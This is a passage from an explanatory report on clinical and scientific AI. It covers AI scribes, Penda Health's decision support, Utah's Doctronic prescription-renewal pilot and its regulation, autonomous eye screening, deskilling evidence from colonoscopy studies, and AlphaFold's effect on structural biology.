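An ambient scribe is software that records and transcribes a consultation, then uses a language model to pick out what belongs in the record and draft the medical note. The doctor still has to check the draft, as Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* (2025) reports. She can catch mistakes more easily than a radiologist reviewing an AI's reading, because she heard what the patient said. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the draft reminds her of them.

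Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, while those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot did not save a significant amount of time. For a doctor who spends two hours a day on notes, 9.5% is about 11 minutes. The doctors used the scribes for only around a third of their visits, so the saving on those visits was probably larger.

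A trial at the University of Wisconsin found a somewhat clearer benefit. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, 66 clinicians received an AI scribe in random order over 24 weeks, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the scribe saved about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) of documentation a day. Clinicians using it also felt less exhausted by work and less detached from other people, but their sense of professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. The software company did not fund the trial, according to Afshar and Baumann (2026) in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*.

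The evidence that AI scribes reduce burnout is weaker than the evidence that they save time. Clinicians knew whether they had a scribe and rated their own exhaustion, so part of the improvement may be relief at getting help. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports only "potential benefits" for burnout. UCSF DoC-IT's *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* describes a much-quoted study of over 1,400 clinicians at two other health systems, which reported that burnout fell from 51% to 29%. But that study had no randomized control group, and clinicians who liked the tool may have been more willing to keep answering surveys.

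Doctors in the UCLA trial reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and the researchers recorded one mild safety event. In Wisconsin, the quality of the notes did not fall, and the diagnosis codes used for billing became more accurate. More accurate coding can raise a hospital's income even if it sees no more patients, because American insurers often pay more for patients whose records show more serious illness.

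Hospitals could also use the time for extra appointments. The two trials were designed mainly to measure documentation time and well-being, so they are poor evidence on whether that happens. Twenty-two minutes is enough for about one more visit a day, but it is less than 5% of an eight-hour day. Under the formula in the first section, with an elasticity of 0.5, a saving of that size would reduce the number of doctors needed by about 2%. If doctors went home earlier instead, the number needed would not change.

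### Checking decisions in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients usually see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and treat patients on their own, often with no senior colleague to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult to check their work. As the officer fills in the patient's record, the software sends her findings and decisions to an OpenAI model, which has instructions to follow Kenyan guidelines. The officer sees green if the model finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a likely error. Only a red alert interrupts her, and she can overrule it.

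The first large study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, Korom and colleagues (2025) report that officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They estimate that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. OpenAI was Penda's partner in the study. Doctors counted the errors from written records, so officers who wrote fuller notes might appear to make fewer mistakes even if they treated patients the same way.

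At first, showing officers the alerts made little difference. Between 35% and 40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as for officers whose software ran unseen in the background. Penda then coached officers individually, tracked how they responded to alerts and rewarded good use of the tool, and the share fell to about 20%. Korom and colleagues conclude that their results depended on this effort as well as on fitting the tool into the officers' normal work.

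A randomized trial in 2025 then measured whether patients got better, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

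The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups' patients came from different clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients, while at another they saw 90 of 675. Adjusting for this difference is reasonable, but the benefit appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that patients did better.

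Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits rated the officers' work more highly when the officers had AI. The odds that the experts considered the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. However, the tool may have improved the notes more than the care, since most outcomes that depended less on reading the notes changed little. Officers with AI were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly, and they diagnosed high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition about as often as officers without it.

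It may also have helped patients in ways the trial could not detect. Treatment seldom fails within two weeks in primary care, whoever provides it. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admissions. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Epocrates that turning better decisions into measurable benefit is "much more challenging".

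Experts also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial, each of which flagged a problem with an officer's decision. They considered the AI's advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, and the advice was good in at least 634 of those. Officers may have ignored so much of the advice because Penda had added no incentives to follow it during the trial.

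This fits the argument in the previous section that clinicians often make worse decisions when they depart from an AI's advice. But AI Consult cannot examine a patient. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home an infant who turned out to have a heart defect. She still had to listen to the child's heart to hear the abnormal sound.

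Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes with or without the tool, so the tool gives Penda no reason to employ fewer officers. The tool cost about four cents per patient, and officers with AI spent 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this." Doctors' jobs in richer countries may be the most exposed to a tool like this, if it makes less highly trained staff good enough to do some of their work. Sub-Saharan Africa has few doctors to replace, with about 0.3 per 1,000 people.

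### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Patients with long-term conditions need new prescriptions every few months, and somebody has to decide whether the drug is still suitable. In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic makes that decision. The usual steps are:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label.
2. The software compares the prescription with a national pharmacy database.
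3. A chatbot asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any lab tests that are due.
4. The AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs that the AI may renew, including vitamin E, blood thinners, antidepressants and birth control pills. It excludes controlled substances such as opioids. The AI may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

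Doctors' involvement is meant to shrink in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The pilot has moved more slowly than its publicity suggested. Doctors were still approving every renewal after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. One reason may be that the first phase is longer than it looks, because the threshold for completing it is 250 renewals for each class of drug, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by the law firm Dinsmore.

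#### What the first results show

The state has published results from the first five months, based on a small number of patients and on reviews by Doctronic's own doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest. After a second doctor reviewed the remaining cases, the share of recommendations that at least one doctor considered appropriate rose to 97%. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the first doctor's reasons for not agreeing included missing lab results.

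Out of 100 requests, the AI would approve 72, including about two for which neither doctor thought it had enough information. With no doctor checking beforehand, those two would go to the pharmacy. The monthly samples in phase three would show the state how often this happens, but at least nine out of ten such renewals would go unreviewed.

Doctors also thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them for clinical reasons. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would save doctors time, but it would probably also let through more renewals that a doctor would have stopped. Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal, so it has a commercial reason to accept this trade-off.

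The agreement doesn't set a minimum rate at which Doctronic's AI must match doctors' decisions before it can move to the next phase. Utah was stricter in its second pilot, with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs. Legion needs more than 98% agreement with doctors in its first 250 cases and more than 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic would have met neither standard. But a higher threshold isn't necessarily better. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other. If two careful doctors agree less than 98% of the time, an AI could reach that figure only if its reviewers approved cases they would otherwise have questioned.

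Before these results came out, the state had cited a much higher figure, saying that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). That number appears to come from the company's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. Those patients had new complaints, so the study provides little evidence of how well the AI judges whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

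#### Who answers for a mistake

Utah has promised not to enforce certain laws, including those against unlicensed practice, while Doctronic keeps to its agreement with the state, but it has not given the AI a medical licence. The promise also protects a doctor from discipline for being named as the prescriber on a renewal the AI decided, even though she has had no contact with the patient.

Under the agreement, patients keep their legal remedies, including the right to sue. Doctronic is responsible for monitoring the system and must cover any claims against the state agencies involved. The state also had the company change its terms to make liability clearer. It is still uncertain how a court would decide whether an AI had been negligent, or how much blame to assign to the named doctor.

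Regulators can normally suspend or remove the licence of a doctor who renews prescriptions carelessly. The nearest equivalent for Doctronic is that Utah can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. This could be a powerful sanction because it would stop every Doctronic renewal at once, whereas disciplining one doctor leaves the rest at work.

#### The medical board's objections

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after it began. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argues that each renewal requires a new clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gives the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (quoted in Perrone, 2026,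 *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. This answers the board's concern about phase one, but not about the later phases. The state has since set up a working group with the board, started an independent evaluation, and removed at least one drug, a treatment for irregular heartbeats, from the program.

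Smith's example is a good reason to ask about ulcers, which a chatbot can do. The objection is stronger when the patient doesn't know the answer. Someone who is bleeding slowly may feel only tired, but a doctor with her blood tests might notice the bleeding. The pilot began without requiring access to the patient's health record. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of AI Policy weighed the benefits of such access against how little information clinicians often have when they renew prescriptions. The slides for the board list better health-record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

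Doctronic's best argument is the comparison with ordinary renewals, which, its proposal points out, clinicians often approve without any contact with the patient. An AI that asks eight sets of questions each time could be safer than a busy doctor who clicks "approve". Patients who run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment also come to harm. But nobody has compared the AI's renewals with ordinary ones. Three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledged that the office had no robust evidence of benefit. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit.

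Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, objects that agreement with doctors measures whether the AI follows the usual procedure, not whether it prevents harm from drugs. To measure harm, Utah would need to follow patients over time, ideally alongside similar patients who renewed through a doctor. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that the state should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes licensing AI, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their income. Doctors may well have such fears, but the missing evidence is no less important.

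Renewals take up a lot of doctors' time, but AI isn't the only way to reduce the work. Doctronic's own proposal cites an AMA article with the headline claim that doctors can save two hours a day by writing prescriptions for a full year. Doctronic's Oskowitz hopes that AI will also order routine tests and analyse the results, so that each doctor can manage thousands more patients. Unless people wanted far more care, that would require far fewer doctors. Another company in Utah's programme, Nolla Health, is already moving into first prescriptions for acne, according to Yesil. That requires deciding what the patient has, not just whether to continue a treatment someone else chose.

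### American and European rules

In the United States, states decide who may practise medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including software. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under state regulation. Some experts think it is also a device that needs the FDA's permission. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether the company had sought that permission.

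Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided that they can check the basis of its recommendations. A tool like AI Consult might qualify, but one that deals directly with patients and makes the decision itself fits the exemption poorly. An FDA spokesperson said in July 2026 that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots, but the agency has also indicated that it will take a hands-off approach. The main federal obstacle for Doctronic is therefore a law that the FDA shows little interest in enforcing, though a future administration could quickly change that.

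Prescribing raises a separate problem. The federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law", and Utah's agreement leaves federal law in force. Putting a licensed doctor's name on each renewal may be enough to comply, even though the doctor plays no part in the decision.

Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies. Iowa, Idaho and several other states have gone further and considered bills that would let such services hold a licence, and the Cicero Institute supplied the model text for many of them. A licence would be a bigger change than Utah's waiver, which is temporary and applies to one company's product for one task.

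Payment can be as much of an obstacle as permission. Medicare's rule on final reads is an example in radiology. Doctronic avoids the problem because patients pay the $4 themselves. This works for a cheap renewal, but insurers would probably need to pay for an AI that replaced longer visits.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from an independent certification body, with stricter requirements where an error could cause more harm. The regulation doesn't forbid autonomous diagnosis, and in 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification for software that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, but that requirement does not yet apply.

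Prescribing is harder to automate in Europe. National laws decide who may prescribe, and the EU directive on cross-border healthcare defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession. A European country would have to change its own law to copy Utah, and pharmacies in other member states might not have to accept the resulting prescriptions. Patients' legal position is becoming clearer, however, because a revised EU directive treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

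### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetic eye screening shows what happens once an autonomous AI is permitted and paid for. Diabetes can damage the retina without causing symptoms until it is too late to save the patient's sight, so guidelines recommend regular checks. An assistant at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and IDx-DR, the software introduced in the radiology section, either refers her to an eye specialist or advises her to come back in a year.

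The FDA authorized it in 2018, after a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. Unlike Utah, the FDA required this evidence before any patient relied on the software's answer. Since 2021, American clinics have had a billing code for automated eye examinations, so they can charge for one that no doctor has read.

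The main benefit seems to be that more people get checked. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination during their normal clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. Most of the referred patients went without an examination, so the AI's availability during the visit mattered more than how accurate it was relative to a specialist.

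AI eye examinations spread slowly in the United States even after they were permitted and insurers began paying for them. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 insurance claims for them up to mid-2023, in a country with tens of millions of diabetics. A clinic has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and see enough diabetic patients to cover the cost.

Where specialists are scarce, the software can help them serve more patients. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and colleagues (2023) ran a trial at a retina clinic in Bangladesh, randomly choosing the days on which it used autonomous AI. On those days, patients whose eyes the AI cleared could leave without seeing the specialist. The clinic completed about 40% more visits per specialist hour than on days without AI, and the specialists spent more of their time on patients who needed treatment.

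## Loss of skill: colonoscopy and the training of experts

Most studies of doctors who use AI measure how well they work while using it. Regular use may also change how well they work without it, and the best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy. In this examination, a specialist called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large intestine and removes growths that could turn into cancer, mainly adenomas. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer.

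A single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas, according to Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Some never come into the camera's view, and others appear on the screen but the endoscopist doesn't recognize them. AI helps with the second problem by analysing the video live and drawing a green box around anything that looks like a polyp, the general term for growths such as adenomas.

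Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that adopted this software in late 2021. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the software was on for some dates and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

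Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most. They suspect that the endoscopists came to rely on the software and searched less carefully without it. In an earlier experiment, endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the screen when they had AI, as if waiting for the software's box to appear. This would be a change of habit, as doctors with an average of 28 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like.

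### Other explanations for the fall

The Polish endoscopists were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The endoscopists may have been seeing different patients rather than working much harder, because Poland had suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. A much heavier workload would matter because tired or hurried doctors miss more. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking, which would have helped to show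 whether their workload was much heavier.

The later patients were somewhat younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower for the later patients than for the earlier ones. The adjustment can't remove unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

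Rates fell most at the two centres where they started highest. Those early rates may have been partly due to luck, which wouldn't have lasted. But by the same reasoning, rates should have risen at the centres that started low, and they fell at all four.

With AI switched on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those 734 patients, compared with 28% of patients examined without AI a few months earlier. A meta-analysis of 28 randomized trials, cited in the review *Colorectal Cancer*, found that AI raises the detection rate by about 20% in relative terms, which would have brought the Polish rate to 34%. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the endoscopists were searching less well even with AI's help. If they were searching less well, some of those trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups were also using it on other patients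 and may have searched less well without it.

The fall may also have done less harm than its size suggests. Endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers (eight compared with six). These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian rates in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

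| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got measurably worse. For the experienced endoscopists, the uncertainty range runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher, which excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians paid little attention to the software, which didn't improve their results. If so, it was unlikely to change their habits.

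A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one because endoscopists used AI for some patients and not for others during the same period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who had high detection rates at the start improved. They may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could have hidden a small loss of skill. Even so, the result counts against the idea that alternating between AI and unaided work generally makes endoscopists worse.

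The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The Polish result is a good reason to run a proper trial, but two later studies found no decline, so it is weak evidence that AI generally erodes experienced doctors' skills.

### The skill that checking requires

Even a small loss of skill could matter if the doctor's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. In the hypothetical case from the section on doctors' judgement, a doctor's review raised an AI's accuracy from 90% to 90.5%. If she lost some skill and corrected only 40 of the AI's 100 errors instead of 50, accuracy would fall to 89.5%, and patients would do better without her review.

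The endoscopist has to find what the software misses. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two gastroenterologists in Israel who wrote to the journal about the Polish study, point out that AI has limited effect on detecting serrated polyps, which can look much like the normal lining. Current software also doesn't warn endoscopists when they withdraw the camera too fast or leave part of the bowel unseen. An endoscopist who has got used to watching for the software's boxes may miss serrated polyps even with the AI on.

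People do forget skills after relying on automation for long enough. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a study of accountants who had used automated software, though not AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The Polish and Norwegian studies are much too short to reveal this kind of loss.

### Trainees who never learn

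An experienced doctor who loses a skill can probably recover it with practice, but a trainee who relies on AI from the start may never learn it. An article in Nature Medicine calls this "never-skilling", according to Developments Today. The article also warns of "false proficiency", in which a trainee seems competent until they lose access to the AI, according to the training company OnlineMedEd. In The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), the doctor Rachael Bedard writes that she uses AI all the time and trusts her own mastery of what doctors do, but worries about students who haven't acquired it yet.

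A randomized trial by researchers at Anthropic, also described by Lenharo, supports the worry, although it tested software engineers. All 52 did a basic coding task with access to instructions and the web, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards on what they had learned, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The trial covered only one short task, so it doesn't show what happens over years of training.

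Evidence from trainee endoscopists suggests the opposite. Orzeszko and colleagues compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each of six Polish doctors did after training, all without AI. Three of the doctors had trained with AI and three without it. Compared with the others, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in more patients (35.5% versus 30.3%). They also found more serrated polyps and spent about a minute longer looking.

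With 6,000 patients, this difference is statistically significant, but the comparison is between only six doctors. Trainees' detection rates vary widely, from 14% to 36% in one study that Orzeszko and colleagues cite, so the three trained with AI may simply have been better endoscopists. In Norway, the less experienced group lost most of their improvement when they stopped using AI, after adjustment for which doctors did the examinations. Three of the seven did fewer than 30 examinations in that period, and no group trained without AI, so the trial can't show whether AI helped or hindered their learning.

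If both the coding trial and the Polish comparison are right, their results may differ because the AI left more of the task to the learner in one than in the other. The coding assistant could write the answer, while the green box only showed a trainee where to look. She still had to steer the camera, decide whether the growth was real and remove it. She may also have learned from the frequent alerts to look more thoroughly, as Orzeszko and colleagues suggest. On this view, AI that gives feedback on a trainee's work threatens her skills much less than AI that does the work for her.

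### Routine work and scientific judgement

Junior scientists also learn by doing routine work. Zhang points out that doctoral students in social science learn to run statistical analyses, code interviews (label the themes in them), review the literature and reply to referees, all of which AI agents can now do. He argues that checking work takes the same expertise as producing it. One of his examples is difference-in-differences, a method that estimates the effect of a policy by comparing changes in places that adopted it with changes in places that didn't. It assumes that, without the policy, both would have followed the same trend. A student who has worked through such a study by hand, rather than only learning which command to run, can see when an AI has tested that assumption wrongly.

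AI may also widen the gap between what researchers can produce and what they can check. Zhang notes that someone trained in one or two methods can now get working code for five or more. Each new method adds results that that person may not know how to question.

His general claim is too strong, because some results can be checked without knowing how to produce them. A chemist can test whether a molecule binds to its target without knowing how to design one that does, and a computer can check a formal proof. The problem is greatest where the main check is another person's judgement, such as whether a theme is really present in a set of interviews. Some routine work also teaches little. A student who no longer spends weeks formatting data might complete more studies and learn more from them, if she makes the important decisions herself.

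Supervisors still have a reason to let AI do the work, because they get the analysis sooner, while the effects of poor training appear years later and often in another laboratory. If employers also hire fewer juniors, which a later section covers, fewer people will get the practice.

### When an old skill stops mattering

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. The surgeon Nabil Chehade used to worry that younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix a problem if something went wrong. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, he says that 15 or 20 years later "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can deal with many of those complications without doing so.

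This argument holds when the AI is reliable and available whenever patients need it. A clinic whose polyp software breaks down can postpone routine colonoscopies until the software works again. An emergency department can't postpone treatment, so its doctors need to be able to manage without AI unless the AI almost never fails.

The argument doesn't work where the AI makes mistakes that only a skilled person would notice, because those mistakes happen even when the AI is always available. It also takes time for new methods to make an old skill unnecessary. In Chehade's example it took 15 or 20 years, and in the meantime some patients still needed a surgeon who could open the abdomen. Doctors who trained before AI could fill a similar gap, but only until they retire.

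Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study. An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps could concentrate on getting the whole bowel on camera and deciding what each growth is. That would be a good exchange, but the Polish detection rate shows no sign of it. The rate with AI on was no higher than the unaided rate before AI was introduced.

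### Practice without AI and other remedies

In a 2026 survey cited by Lenharo, 77% of American doctors and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The most common proposal for preventing this is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduling such practice and auditing performance with and without AI separately, so that hospitals notice a decline. Zhang advises researchers to run some analyses by hand and to write a first draft before reading the AI's.

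The evidence for this remedy is mixed. After AI arrived, the Polish endoscopists still did 47% of their examinations without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. The Japanese hospital split its patients about equally between aided and unaided examinations and had no decline. If the Polish effect is real, unaided work is not enough by itself, and endoscopists may also need to track their own results over time.

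Doctors could also commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. This didn't make them more accurate in the trials described earlier, but those trials measured accuracy at the time, not whether the doctors kept their skills.

Schools could require trainees to demonstrate a skill before allowing AI to take over the task. An educator quoted in AMA's *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?* asks whether trainees should show that they can write a note before AI writes their notes. Aquifer's *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI* reports that teachers can no longer rely on notes and case summaries as evidence of a student's own reasoning, so at least some assessment would have to be done without AI.

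AI can also make students do more of the reasoning. University of Wisconsin SMPH's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) reports that students at Johns Hopkins work through cases written by AI and then have to defend their diagnoses to it. Dyrda's *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (2026) reports that Banner Health, an American hospital system, reviews every AI tool before trainees can use it. These precautions are sensible, but Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

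Practising without AI may also put patients at risk. In the months after the Polish centres adopted the software, examinations without it found adenomas in about three fewer patients per hundred than examinations with it. Practising on recorded videos would avoid this risk, but it would only let the endoscopist practise recognizing adenomas on the screen. She would still need real examinations or a realistic simulator to practise moving the camera to bring adenomas into view.

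## Structural biology after AlphaFold

In clinics that use AI, it has mostly taken over narrow tasks such as drafting notes, but in structural biology it seemed to take over the central task of a whole specialty. Structural biologists find the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. In July 2021 the AI company Google DeepMind published predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins, free for anyone to use. Economists have since measured what happened to the scientists who find these shapes by experiment and to the biologists who use them.

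### Finding a shape by experiment

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The shape helps determine what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Scientists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but before 2020 they could reliably learn the shape of an unfamiliar protein only by experiment.

The most common experimental method for determining a protein's structure is X-ray crystallography. A researcher purifies the protein, grows it into a crystal and fires X-rays at it. The crystal scatters the X-rays into a pattern, and she uses the pattern to calculate where the atoms are. The pattern lacks some of the information she needs, so she usually starts from a rough model of the protein. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), she instead freezes many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice, combines hundreds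 of thousands of images into a three-dimensional map, and fits the atoms into it. Cryo-EM works better for large proteins and for those that won't form crystals.

Determining a single protein structure experimentally can take years and cost $100,000 to $300,000, according to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026). Most attempts fail. A large-scale American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 produced structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that five decades of experiments produced public structures for about 130,000 different proteins, less than 0.1% of those known.

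### What AlphaFold predicts

AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's amino-acid sequence with the sequences of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. A neural network trained on about 170,000 experimental structures combines many such clues to predict the protein's shape. It also gives a confidence score for each amino acid's predicted position.

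DeepMind tested the system in a contest held every two years, in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. The organizers score each prediction out of 100 and treat 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Until 2016 the winning team's average rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. By July 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

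AlphaFold's predictions still contain errors. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared about 100 of them with experimental structures. About 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were clearly misplaced. Experiments aren't perfect either, but two crystal structures of the same protein differ only about half as much as a prediction and an experimental structure do.

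A bigger limitation is that AlphaFold 2 usually predicts one shape for one chain. Many proteins change shape as they work, and biologists often want to know what a protein looks like when it is bound to a drug or to other proteins. Working out how a mutation causes disease can also require near-atomic accuracy. For proteins with few known relatives, AlphaFold has less evolutionary evidence to use, and its confidence scores are lower.

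Later systems filled some of these gaps. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts complexes that include several proteins, DNA or small molecules such as drugs. In February 2026 DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, announced another system. Its predictions of how drugs bind and what antibodies look like impressed scientists, but Scientific American reports that the company is keeping the system proprietary. Predicting how proteins move is still a problem. ISTA's *Toward experiment-guided AlphaFold* describes an attempt to capture this movement by combining AlphaFold with experimental data.

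### Why the experiments continued

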